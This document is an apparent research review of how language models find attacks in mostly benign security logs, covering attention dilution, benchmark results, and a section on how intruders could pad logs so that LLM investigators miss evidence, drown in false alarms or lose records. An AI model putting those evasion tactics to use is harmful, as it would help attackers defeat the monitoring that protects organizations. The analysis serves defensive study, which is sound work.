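Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, ran an experiment closer to a security investigation. They generated logs of 25 to 500 bank transactions. Each log contained a single error, such as a wrong balance or a payment made twice, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to identify the faulty transaction and the type of error. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the one with detailed results, accuracy fell sharply as the log grew. Reasoning helped with short logs but made almost no difference with the longest ones.

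Bansal and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The model uses the same attention mechanism to produce each reasoning token, so a token can carry information from the faulty entry only in proportion to the attention weight that entry gets. If that weight is tiny at every step, writing more steps doesn't help. The researchers acknowledge a gap in this argument: a single step that attends to the right entry can copy it into the reasoning, where later steps can use it. A model that checks the log entry by entry might do this.

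The experiment doesn't show that dilution caused the fall, because a longer bank log also makes the task harder by adding balances to check and correct entries that a model could wrongly flag. Longer logs make real security investigations harder in the same way. The fall in accuracy matters to an investigator whatever its cause, though the experiment used small models.

### What the formula leaves out

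A model can still answer correctly when the evidence has a low weight. With a million other tokens and a margin of 10, the evidence has only 2% of the weight, but that is still 22,000 times as much as any other token. If the other tokens, averaged together, don't favor a particular answer, the evidence may still determine the result. A real model also has many heads and layers, and one head that concentrates its weight on the evidence can be enough to pass it on to the next layer.

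Scores are not equal in practice either. Ghaffari and colleagues assume that the scores of the other tokens vary randomly around an average, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Some token will then score unusually high by chance, and the more tokens there are, the higher the top score tends to be. To stay ahead of it, the evidence needs a margin of roughly

σ√(2 ln N),

which is 3.7σ for a thousand tokens and 5.3σ for a million. This grows more slowly than ln N, but the results don't conflict. The square root describes the minimum needed to keep up with the strongest competitor, while the combined weight of all the others may demand more.

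Rounding can erase a small margin between tokens' scores. To save memory, a model can store its record of earlier tokens in a coarse number format. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes the effect of an 8-bit format on inputs of about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The total weight hardly changed, but the scores took so few distinct values that 60 to 120 tokens shared each one. Tokens with the same score get the same weight, even if one scored slightly higher before rounding.

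### Making attention sharper

Several researchers have tried to counter dilution by changing the softmax formula. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln N, where N is the length of the input and the model learns s during training. In the simple case above, the evidence then has the weight

w = N^(sm) / (N^(sm) + N).

If sm is greater than 1, this weight rises with length instead of falling. With sm = 1.5, the weight is 0.97 at a thousand tokens and 0.999 at a million. Nakanishi reports that models with this formula learned faster and were better at finding key information in long inputs. Models that switched to it during or after training gained part of the benefit.

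Researchers still debate how much to sharpen attention. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that ln N is the right factor in a simplified model. A much smaller factor leaves all tokens with nearly the same content, while a much larger one makes each token attend only to itself, so it gets no information from the others. This result supports the scaling already used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proved more generally that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top, and can range from the square root of ln N to the square of ln N. One fixed formula may therefore suit ordinary prose better than a log full of similar lines, or the reverse.

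Sharper attention can also do harm, because it gives more weight to whichever token already has the most, even if that token is a distractor. Veličković and colleagues point out that giving all the weight to the top token would lower accuracy for this reason, so they sharpened attention only where it was spread out. In their tiny network, this raised accuracy with 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%, recovering little of the loss. Gemma 2B benefited more clearly when trained with the adjustment, improving on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

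The Differential Transformer calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts part of one from the other, so that weight on irrelevant tokens can cancel. Veličković and colleagues doubt that this avoids dilution, because both sets may already be spread out before the subtraction. Sparse attention gives weight to only some tokens. If a model keeps 2,000 of a million tokens, evidence with a margin of 10 gets a weight of 0.92 instead of 0.02, provided it is among those kept.

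Bansal and colleagues briefly train the model on the input it is about to analyse, without changing the formula. After the model processes the input once, they train it to predict short stretches of the text. This training changes only the part of the model that determines what each token looks for. It raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on subsets of two long-document benchmarks. The gains are consistent with poor matching contributing to the losses, but training on a document could also help in other ways.

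It is unclear how well such changes carry over to large models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested Scalable-Softmax and the Differential Transformer among other changes, and its overall conclusion is the one in its title. But its models were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, too short for dilution to matter much. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), Scalable-Softmax helped models find a hidden passkey in long texts with almost every position encoding tested, but the results still depended on the encoding. This agrees with the experiments on blanks and masks, in which both competition and distance did harm. No change to softmax would fix the losses with masked filler, since that filler already has no weight.

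### Effects that a token count cannot explain

Hard negatives usually do more damage than random text of the same length, so the harm can't depend only on the number of tokens. The formula can account for this if some irrelevant tokens score higher than others. When the evidence scores 10 higher than ordinary tokens, one distractor token that scores as high as the evidence takes as much weight as 22,000 ordinary ones. But this explanation relies on the scores rather than the length, and most experiments don't measure scores.

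Token count also doesn't explain why most models in the logic test by Islam and colleagues coped with 128 irrelevant rules, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse with far fewer. The rules are short, so the input probably fits into a few thousand tokens, where a model with a comfortable margin would lose little. The good results therefore don't refute dilution, but they show that adding irrelevant statements doesn't always noticeably hurt performance.

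Hong and colleagues hid a fact in long texts and found that all 18 models did better on average when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Both versions contain the same sentences, so length doesn't explain the difference. The result is surprising because one might expect a stray fact to stand out more in a coherent essay. Perhaps a connected argument holds more of a model's attention, but nobody has tested this explanation.

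Ghaffari and colleagues kept the input length constant at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and had models look up a value in one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated filler. Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7% when all the records shared one format but concerned different people or things. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and the experiment was small. Preprocessed security logs also consist of records in a single format.

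## How well do language models find attacks in mostly benign security logs?

Language models find many attacks in system logs, but two of the leading models of 2025 also flagged most of the harmless activity they read. In a newer test, where models search the logs themselves, the best model's reports cited no harmless records but left out about half of the attack steps provable from the logs. The main benchmarks don't vary the amount of benign material while keeping the attack the same, so it is hard to tell how much that amount contributes to either problem.

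### Four tasks and five models

Anand and colleagues tested five models on AuditBench, their set of 51 short recordings of system activity. They made 25 on their own machines and cut the other 26 from the DARPA data. For most tests they used compact, preprocessed logs. They tested raw logs only from Linux machines, so the models apparently saw the five-minute recording of 1,229,728 raw lines only in its 5,198-line version.

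The benchmark has four tasks: triaging alerts and looking for lateral movement, persistence (changes that let an intruder keep access to a machine), and exfiltration (the theft of data). The table shows the results on the DARPA recordings. For triage, the table lists only false alarms, because all five models flagged every attack recording and the scoring makes that easy.

| Model | Triage: benign chunks flagged (of 145) | Lateral movement: found (of 19) / false alarms | Persistence: found (of 4) / false alarms | Exfiltration: found (of 2) / false alarms |
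|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 1 / 15 | 2 / 18 | 2 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 115 | 7 / 30 | 3 / 22 | 2 / 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 6 / 33 | 4 / 34 | 2 / 22 |

False alarms are the main error in triage, but in the search for lateral movement each of the five models also missed most of the attacks. The smaller model in each family did about as well as the larger one, though all five are now out of date.

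Some of the misses depend on the threshold the researchers chose. The models rated each finding as low, medium or high in suspicion, and only high ratings counted. Across all the recordings, GPT-5 rated 2 of the 24 lateral movement attacks as high and another 7 as medium. Counting medium ratings would therefore raise its total to 9, but it would also add between 12 and 20 false alarms in about 81,000 lines. In triage, the same change would make GPT-5 flag another 47 of 166 benign chunks, so a looser threshold is not a general solution.

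### Suspicious names

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or scheduled tasks. One harmless recording contained scripts called invis.vbs and login_keys_64bit.bat, which GPT-5 mini took as signs of password theft. In another, a scheduled task named clear_logs ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. The explanations also cited the order of events in 17 of the 19 cases, and sometimes a burst of activity.

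Such records are naturally occurring hard negatives. Some would make a careful analyst suspicious too. The researchers judged that four of the 19 would be difficult to label without knowing more about the organization, including one where someone had turned off system integrity checks.

A model that judges programs by their names will also tend to miss renamed hacking tools, as with the one in the logs that Sun, Zhang and colleagues showed to several models. Such a model will tend to flag an administrator's harmless scripts if their names look suspicious.

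The five models seldom raised the same false alarms. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 each came from only one or two models, and Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several models could reduce the number. But agreement among four models was bound to be rare, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick raised few false alarms in triage. Four or more models wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 benign chunks, compared with about 3 if the models had erred independently at the rates in the table. A vote among the models would remove most of Gemini's false alarms, but some harmless activity misleads models from different companies.

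### The same events in two formats

The Gemini models' false alarms depended heavily on the format of the log, so the amount of benign activity can't explain why there were so many. The five benign recordings that Anand and colleagues made themselves exist in a compact form and a raw form, with identical events and similar numbers of tokens per chunk. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 18 of 21 chunks in the compact form and 2 of 32 in the raw form. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 of 21 and 7 of 32.

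Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better at finding persistence in raw logs than in the compact form. It found all five attacks in the raw logs without a false alarm, but in the compact form it found four and raised eight false alarms. The conversion may remove details that show an event is harmless, or the format may be unfamiliar to the model, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact form on all four tasks, though for persistence the difference was a single attack.

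### Does a longer piece of log make models worse?

Anand and colleagues came closest to an experiment on length when they varied the size of the chunks. They used the compact form of their own recordings and the two Gemini models, which can take in up to a million tokens. Every setting covered the same recordings, so larger chunks meant fewer chunks.

| Lines per chunk | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
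|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, benign chunks flagged: Flash | 26 of 39 | 18 of 21 | 10 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Triage, benign chunks flagged: Pro | 29 of 39 | 18 of 21 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Persistence attacks found, of 5: Flash | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence attacks found, of 5: Pro | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exfiltration attacks found, of 5: Flash | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Exfiltration attacks found, of 5: Pro | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
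| False alarms for lateral movement: Flash | 25 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms for lateral movement: Pro | 17 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

In triage, the false positive rate rises with chunk size while the number of false flags falls. Both trends follow from the way the benchmark counts. Suppose that Flash finds something suspicious in two out of three benign stretches of 200 lines, whatever surrounds them. A chunk of 400 lines contains two such stretches and escapes only if both look harmless, so the chance of a flag is

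1 − (1/3)² ≈ 89%.

This simple model predicts that about 99% of harmless 800-line chunks will be flagged, close to the observed rates of 86% and 91%. As the chunks get longer, their number falls from 39 to 7, so there are fewer to flag. The rise in the rate therefore doesn't show that longer inputs confuse the language models. It does make their verdicts useless, because at 1,600 lines both language models flagged every chunk of every harmless recording.

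False alarms for lateral movement also became rarer with larger chunks, although the benchmark counts individual events in this case. Reading the recordings takes 105 calls with 200-line chunks and 18 with 1,600-line chunks. Flash raised one false alarm for every three to five calls at all four sizes, which is consistent with it tending to report a similar number of events per call regardless of chunk size.

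Longer chunks probably don't explain why Flash went from finding five persistence attacks to three, even though other experiments have found that longer inputs harm performance. The five recordings with persistence attacks have between 140 and 437 lines. Each fits into one chunk at 800 lines per chunk, so raising the limit to 1,600 changes nothing, and raising it from 400 to 800 affects only the longest recording.

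In the test with raw logs, each of the same five recordings fit into a single chunk whether chunks held 2,000 or 4,000 lines, so Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same input twice. It found five attacks the first time and four the second, even though the researchers had used the option meant to make answers repeatable. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of one attack between settings.

The exfiltration recordings are a better test because two of them have more than 3,800 lines in the compact form. Both models found all five attacks with chunks of 400 lines, the benchmark's standard size, and fewer with either shorter or longer chunks. On raw logs, both found all four attacks at the standard size of 1,000 lines and only two at each of the other three sizes. Performance peaked at the standard size in all four comparisons, which would be odd if only chunk length had changed, so something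 else may have differed between the standard runs and the others.

Anand and colleagues conclude that performance is fairly stable across chunk sizes, though they note that the smallest chunks sometimes leave out necessary context. Each setting has only five attacks, too few to show whether performance is stable. If gains and losses were equally likely, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, so even a drop from finding all five attacks to finding none would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

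### A window cut around the attack

AuditBench also removes most of the need to search. Anand and colleagues made most of its attack recordings from the DARPA data by locating a known attack and keeping the ten seconds on either side of it. The DARPA recordings of lateral movement contain about one attack for every 250 lines. HIDBench, another benchmark built on host logs, also gives models windows cut around known attacks.

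This fits AuditBench's assumption that an alert has already pointed to the right moment, but it is weak evidence of how a model would perform if it had to find that moment in days of logs from many machines. The ten benign DARPA recordings cover only 400 seconds in total, and GPT-5 flagged 12 chunks in them. At that rate, it would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day for a single machine. The true figure would probably be lower, because the researchers chose half of these recordings because they contained something that had misled an automatic detector. But even a hundredth of that rate, about 26 false alarms a day per machine, would be too many for an organization with thousands of machines.

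### Investigators that query the log

Like human analysts, a model can also search a log without reading most of it. ExCyTIn-Bench tests this with 7,542 questions about security incidents, which an agent answers by querying a database of 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. A good score shows that an agent can look up a particular fact about an incident when asked, which is easier than working out unprompted what an intruder did.

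*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets agents this harder task. It contains 56 reconstructions of intrusions, based on published reports, with computer-generated logs. Fewer than 0.07% of the 16.4 million records belong to an attack. The main results come from ten of these reconstructions, which contain 1.8 million records, about one in 1,240 of them malicious. The agent starts with three leads, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, without being told which is which. It searches the logs with queries, then submits a report that must cite specific records for each step of the attack.

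The benchmark counts an attack step as acquired if the agent's search results include a set of records sufficient to prove it, and as supported if the agent's report cites such a set. Proving a step can take more than one record. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, and another may show which program process 4312 was. Both are needed to prove that the program created the file.

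On average, eleven models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the steps that the available logs could prove, and their citations supported 25.0%. The table shows seven of the models, with 47 investigations per row.

| Model | Steps acquired | Steps supported by citations | Harmless records cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% | 163 |
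| GPT-5.6-Luna | 49.6% | 27.7% | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% | 207 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 203 |
| MiniMax-M2.1-HS | 19.4% | 4.0% | 243 |

The last column is the most direct evidence about distraction. Roughly four fifths of the records that MiniMax-M2.1-HS cited were harmless, while GPT-6-Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, cited no harmless records. Not every such citation is a mistake, because a harmless record can be legitimate context. The background activity also came from a program, and real activity may be harder to tell from an attack. Still, GPT-6-Astra seems far less prone to mistake ordinary activity for evidence than the models in AuditBench, even though two of its three starting leads were distractors.

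GPT-6-Astra's remaining failures are omissions. Its searches never returned enough evidence for about a quarter of the provable steps. For another 27%, the searches returned enough evidence, but the report didn't cite enough of it. In four fifths of those cases the report cited none of the relevant records, so the step was usually missing entirely rather than lacking a single record.

The irrelevant material may have caused some of these omissions. A step counts as acquired even if its records appeared only as shortened previews among many other search results. The agent may have overlooked them, misjudged them or left them out of the report, and the scores don't show which.

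Steps that required two records were much harder than steps that required one. The eleven models acquired the evidence for 60.1% of single-record steps and cited it for 42.8%. For two-record steps, the figures were 28.1% and 11.6%. A pair is harder to recognize in a large log because either record may look ordinary until the agent has seen the other. The two groups of steps may also differ in other ways that contribute to the gap.

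### Changing which logs are available

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the investigations with parts of the logs missing. The table's second column shows how much of the attack the remaining records could still prove, compared with 97.3% for the full logs. The last two columns compare the eleven models' reports on the partial logs with their reports on the full logs, counting only steps that both sets of logs could prove.

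| Logs available | Steps still provable | Previously supported steps that lost support | Net change in supported steps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only records from individual machines | 85.3% | 35.5% | −1.6 |
| Only network records | 37.3% | 13.2% | +5.8 |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% | 32.9% | −2.2 |
| About half of the network events | 94.7% | 11.6% | +0.5 |
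| All but the proof of one chosen step | 85.3% | 20.7% | −3.1 |
| All but an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% | 25.9% | −2.9 |

With only the machines' own records, the overall score hardly changed, but the reports lost support for more than a third of the steps they had previously covered and gained support for almost as many others. Two investigations with the same score can therefore reveal different parts of the same intrusion. The paper treats this as a lack of robustness to changes in the logs.

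The last row suggests that much of it could simply be ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers removed only harmless records, probably well under 1% of the log, about a quarter of the previously supported steps still lost their support. Agents choose their own queries, so two runs on identical logs could easily differ by this much. The study didn't repeat runs on unchanged logs to measure this variation, and the rows aren't strictly comparable because they cover somewhat different sets of steps.

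Removing so few harmless records also doesn't show how a large amount of noise affects the agents. A better indication comes from 32 steps whose evidence stayed the same when the separate network logs were removed, leaving the agents less irrelevant material to search. All five GPT models then acquired evidence for more of these steps, as expected if the extra logs had been a distraction. But the share for which MiniMax-M3 acquired evidence fell from 62.5% to 40.6%, and GPT-5.6-Terra cited evidence for fewer steps despite acquiring it for slightly more. The 32 steps come from only five groups of incidents, so these results don't settle the effect of noise.

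Shrinking the log also caused problems. In one investigation, with the network logs included, an agent built on MiniMax-M3 found the complete proof that a web server had created a malicious file. After the network logs were removed, the agent queried a source that no longer existed and never found the proof, although the remaining logs still contained it.

### Traces that trigger no alert

An investigator that starts from alerts may never look at the parts of an attack that triggered none. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised servers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The disks contain logs among many other files. Between 30 and 40% of the attack actions had triggered alerts, and the rest had left only traces such as changed configuration files.

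According to the paper, models reliably found what the alerts exposed but often missed traces that triggered no alerts, and they rarely searched a whole disk unprompted. The main score tables don't separate these two kinds of trace, but they show that models averaged 75.4% on malicious files, processes and network addresses, and 58.8% on persistence mechanisms.

The models look better in the same tables than in the paper's conclusion. A conventional scanning method scored 43.6% on malicious files, processes and addresses but only 2.1% on persistence, where the best model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored 79.0%. The models therefore found a great deal that scanning missed. These percentages are average marks, not shares of traces found, because a model earned separate points for finding a problem, giving evidence and identifying the cause. Three of the 23 language models being tested also awarded the marks.

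### Noise, missing knowledge or missing records?

An investigation can fail for reasons other than irrelevant material, most clearly when the proof is missing. In APTInvestBench, no investigator could have proved more than 37.3% of the attack steps from network records alone. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on one of the ten servers because it refused the task every time.

Other failures come from missing information about what an attack looks like or what the investigator wants. Anand and colleagues rewrote their instructions to describe typical attacker behaviour and tell the model to ignore things like temporary files. On the same logs, GPT-5 mini's exfiltration score rose from 0.12 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the true positive rate. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The researchers had looked at false alarms in some of the same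 recordings while rewriting the instructions, so the gain may be smaller on new logs. The new instructions also lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's triage score.

Models also seem to do better on attacks they are familiar with. The easiest server in SecRespond was one that attackers had entered through the Log4j flaw, which has been widely discussed since 2021. The researchers attribute the high scores to the models' knowledge of the flaw. GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection on that server and 55.8% on one infected through a malicious software package. The second attack was also more complicated, so familiarity explains only part of the difference.

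A simple experiment could isolate the effect of noise. Researchers could place the same attack in a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million harmless records, keep every record that proves the attack, and run each version several times. They could start with APTInvestBench, which already specifies which records prove each step. DiagChain, another benchmark from 2026, compares different noise profiles, as Wang, Li and colleagues note in their review of related work. But it has only about 12,800 items of evidence in total, far fewer than a single busy machine can record in five minutes.

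## What could an intruder gain by padding the logs?

An intruder who can't delete the records of an attack may still be able to surround them with harmless ones. The investigator may then miss the evidence, find it but bury it among false alarms, or run out of time, money or stored records. Nobody seems to have published a test of padding against a language model that investigates logs, so the best available evidence comes from related systems and from arithmetic.

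### Which records can an intruder write?

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that intruders write part of the data a security team reads. Starting a program or opening a file creates a record, so an intruder who controls an account can create a great many records. The intruder also chooses some of the wording. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of alert triage with language models, lists several fields that an attacker can write, including command lines, program paths, the titles of code changes and the reasons employees give when they request emergency access.

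Other parts of a log are harder to influence. In *NLLog*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) assume that an intruder can trigger log entries and choose values such as filenames and network addresses, but can't change the fixed wording built into programs, switch off logging or tamper with the detector. An intruder with full control of a machine may be able to switch off its logging, but would find it much harder to reach copies already sent to a central server or another machine's records of the same connection.

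Investigators call attempts to spoil evidence anti-forensics. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a 2006 classification with four methods: destroying, hiding, eliminating and counterfeiting evidence. Padding hides it. The added records are true, because the harmless actions took place, and the evidence of the attack is still in the log, so a second, more careful investigation can find it. That would be impossible if the intruder had deleted it.

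### Missing the evidence

Intruders could hide attacks among harmless activity long before language models existed. In 2002, Wagner and Soto described mimicry attacks, in which an intruder mixes harmless operations with malicious ones until the whole sequence looks normal to a detector. Later detectors turned logs into provenance graphs, which show which program acted on which file or connection. In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues showed that mimicry still worked against several of these detectors, without any change to the attack. Both kinds of detector compare activity with statistics of normal behaviour. A language model also interprets the text of each record, so these results may not carry over to it.

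Ndichu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of padding in logs. Their detector rewrites each log line as a short sentence, such as "Replication Monitor reported a replication timeout". A small text encoder with 22 million parameters turns each sentence into a vector. The detector then averages the vectors of all lines in a session, giving more weight to lines with rare words. A set of decision trees classifies the average as normal or anomalous.

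The researchers added harmless lines to the anomalous sessions. At 50% padding, the share of anomalous sessions that the detector caught fell from 100% to 93.5% on logs from a distributed file system. On logs from a supercomputer, it stayed above 92%, compared with about 96% in the paper's tests without padding. The false positive rate stayed the same because the researchers didn't change the normal sessions.

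An average is easy to dilute. If the original lines have a total weight of W and the padding has a total weight of P, the original lines make up

W / (W + P)

of the session's vector. Suppose that every line has the same weight. Adding half as many lines again reduces the original lines' share to 67%, and adding ten times as many reduces it to 9%. The extra weight for rare words softens this effect if the padding is commonplace. Still, the tested amount was small, and Ndichu and colleagues say that their design is inherently vulnerable to flooding.

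These results are only a rough guide to how padding would affect a language-model investigator. A language model can use attention to pick out a single line instead of averaging its input, although that line's weight may shrink as the input grows. Also, the anomalies in the paper's examples from these two datasets are faults rather than attacks, such as a replication timeout or a kernel crash. The researchers had a third dataset with real attack stages, but they report no padding test on it.

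*MARS* (2026) is a more direct test on language models, though it used evidence about suspected malware instead of logs. The models either classified each sample directly or made claims about it that fixed rules then scored. Adding a large volume of unrelated material had no statistically clear effect on the share of malicious samples that raised an alert. Adding benign-looking material to malicious samples lowered that share by 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.1) with one approach and had no clear effect with the other. This agrees with the finding that material resembling the evidence does more harm than random text, but the effect is small.

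In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find attacks spread over many conversations with an AI agent. The model found 23 of 26 attacks when it read the whole log and 25 when it read a selection of up to 50 highly ranked items. The longest log filled less than 15% of the context window, so truncation can't explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to the amount of harmless material. That may be right, but the difference is only two attacks. The attack scenarios also contain just 22 to 40 messages each, so a selection of up to 50 items may have left out very little, unless the items are smaller than messages. The model did find the attack in the whole log of a scenario called "Benign Flood + Needle", but that scenario has only 22 messages.

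Evidence from real investigations suggests that noise causes language models to miss evidence of attacks. *SHERAGENT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a large internet company that uses language models to trace alerts back to the start of an attack. It examined nearly 200 failures of the company's earlier system. Some occurred because queries returned many irrelevant records, which led the model to overlook critical events or follow the wrong trail. The researchers then built a new system with stricter queries, and log noise still accounted for 33.8% of its incorrect results. As far as the paper shows, this was mostly ordinary noise, but an intruder's padding could have the same effect if it matched the investigator's queries.

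### Burying the evidence in false alarms

Padding can help an intruder even if the investigator never misses an attack. Suppose that a log consists of n chunks, of which one is malicious, and that a model always flags the malicious one. If it also flags each harmless chunk with probability f, it will raise (n − 1)f false alarms on average. The share of its alarms that are real is then

precision = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)f).

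GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks in the triage test by Anand and colleagues, so f is about 8.3%. The table shows what this rate would mean for logs of different lengths. The last column uses Li and colleagues' estimate that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert.

| Chunks in the log | False alarms on average | Precision | Analyst time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
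| 10 | 0.7 | 57% | 7 to 15 minutes |
| 100 | 8 | 11% | 1.4 to 2.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 | 1.2% | 14 to 28 hours |

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that because attacks are rare compared with harmless activity, most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is extremely low, even if the detector catches every attack. In the example with 1,000 chunks, at least half of the alarms would be real only if the model flagged no more than one in 999 harmless chunks, about 1/83 of GPT-5's rate. Padding the logs makes attacks even rarer relative to harmless activity.

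An intruder gains less from padding when the investigator already has to read a lot of harmless material. Adding 90 chunks of padding reduces precision from 57% to 11% in a 10-chunk log, but only from 1.20% to 1.10% in a 1,000-chunk log. Padding is therefore most useful against an investigation that has already narrowed the search to a short period or a single machine. But to affect that search, the padding has to be close to the attack in time or on the same machine, where it is also easiest to link to the intruder.

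The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to flag padding and ordinary benign lines. Padding that resembled an attack would raise many more alarms. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on web requests in which a rule-based detector flagged 15 of 75 ordinary harmless cases and 45 of 57 harmless cases that looked like attacks. With 10 chunks, those rates would give a precision of 36% and 12%, respectively. The language models in the same test flagged between 28% and 40% of the ordinary cases.

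Very dull padding might raise fewer false alarms than ordinary activity, and the number also depends on the task. When GPT-5 searched the DARPA recordings for stolen data, it raised no false alarms in 59,948 lines. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 20,000 lines, but even at that rate an intruder would need an enormous amount of padding to hide a real finding among false alarms.

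The table also treats the model's errors as independent. This doesn't affect the average number of false alarms, but it does affect how much that number varies. If the padding consists of thousands of nearly identical records, a model may flag almost all of them or almost none. An analyst who recognizes that 80 alarms have the same harmless cause can dismiss them together, which would take far less time than the table suggests. But the assumption that the model always catches the attack favours the investigator, because any miss would lower precision further.

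*MARS* offers some evidence that large amounts of irrelevant material make language models more suspicious. The material had no clear effect on alerts for malicious samples, but accuracy on benign samples fell by 5.5 to 11.0 points when models classified samples directly and by 4.4 to 9.9 points when rules scored the models' claims. Some of the wrong labels given to benign samples may have been milder than "malicious".

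An analyst can also miss a real finding within a single report. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, two Google models cited events from the log to support their verdicts. On real attacks, 56% of the events one model cited and 68% of those the other cited belonged to the attack. The rest may have been useful context, but an analyst checking such a report would spend about a third or more of the time on events outside the attack.

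### Running out of time, money or records

Reading a longer log costs more, though the direct cost can be modest. Li and colleagues' system used an average of 379,000 tokens per investigation, which cost about $0.10 and took about three minutes. At that price per token, reading 1,000 chunks of the size Anand and colleagues used would cost roughly $30. A more capable model could cost many times as much, and the defender would pay again for each new investigation.

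Human attention is probably the scarcer resource. People would need at least 14 hours to check all 83 false alarms from the example with 1,000 chunks. If the system by Li and colleagues could check them first, the checks would cost about $8 and take a little over four hours, or much less time if run in parallel, but the system could make mistakes. Either delay could help an intruder who needs only a few hours to copy data and leave.

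Security researchers already recognize that attackers may aim to waste analysts' time. By 2001, public tools could trigger floods of false alerts in network intrusion detectors. MITRE, a US research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS entry AML.T0046, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, describes sending an AI system data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them.

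The current entry also covers flooding AI agents with minor events that have to be audited, or with actions that need human approval. An older copy of the catalogue kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, doesn't have this paragraph, so MITRE must have added it later. The addition is relevant to any investigating agent that hands uncertain cases to a person. But the entry describes what attackers may do and gives no measurements or incidents.

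Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. A fixed-size log file overwrites its oldest entries when full, so doubling the rate of new entries halves the period it covers. An intruder's later activity could therefore overwrite the traces of the original break-in. A large central store is much harder to fill. If one of 1,000 equally busy machines started producing ten times as many records, the total would grow by only 0.9%.

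Expired logs caused 61.8% of the incorrect results from Li and colleagues' system. Its success rate also fell on days when attackers frequently repeated the same actions, especially on cloud machines. The researchers found that the logs of the earliest events behind these repeated alerts had already expired, so the system couldn't trace the alerts to their source. The repetition may not have caused the expiry, because the attacks could have been old. There is no sign that the attackers were trying to mislead the investigation.

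Companies often merge repeated file operations to save space, and Li and colleagues list careless merging as one reason connections between events go missing. An intruder who generates many repeated file operations could therefore cause an investigator to lose evidence, even if the company has plenty of storage.

Logs that survive may still be too long for the investigator, which then has to leave some records out. Suppose a system can pass 10,000 records to a model and picks them at random from 20,000. Each record has a 50% chance of being included, and two records that prove an attack only in combination have a 25% chance of both being included. If padding doubles the log to 40,000 records, those chances fall to 25% and about 6%. Dropping the oldest records instead is no safer, because they often contain the first steps of an intrusion.

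### Padding creates evidence of its own

Padding has a serious drawback for the intruder, because it can draw attention to an intrusion that nobody had noticed. Each added record has a time and usually names a machine, a process or an account, so an analyst who investigates a burst of pointless activity may find the account that the intruder controls. If the analyst labels each action on its own, an alarm about the harmless padding would count as false in the precision calculation, even if it helped to find the intruder.

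The drawback is smaller when someone can create records without controlling an account. A public web server, for example, records requests from anyone on the internet, so the trail leads only to the addresses that sent them. These records are also less likely to be near the traces of an intruder already inside the network.

Language models may treat unusual volume as suspicious, which would make a flood of log entries hard to pass off as normal. Anand and colleagues found that the models' explanations for common false alarms sometimes cited a large amount of activity in a short time as a reason for suspicion. But these explanations were of harmless events, and nobody varied the volume to see how it changed the models' verdicts. If models flag any burst of activity, padding could also cause more false alarms, which an intruder might want.

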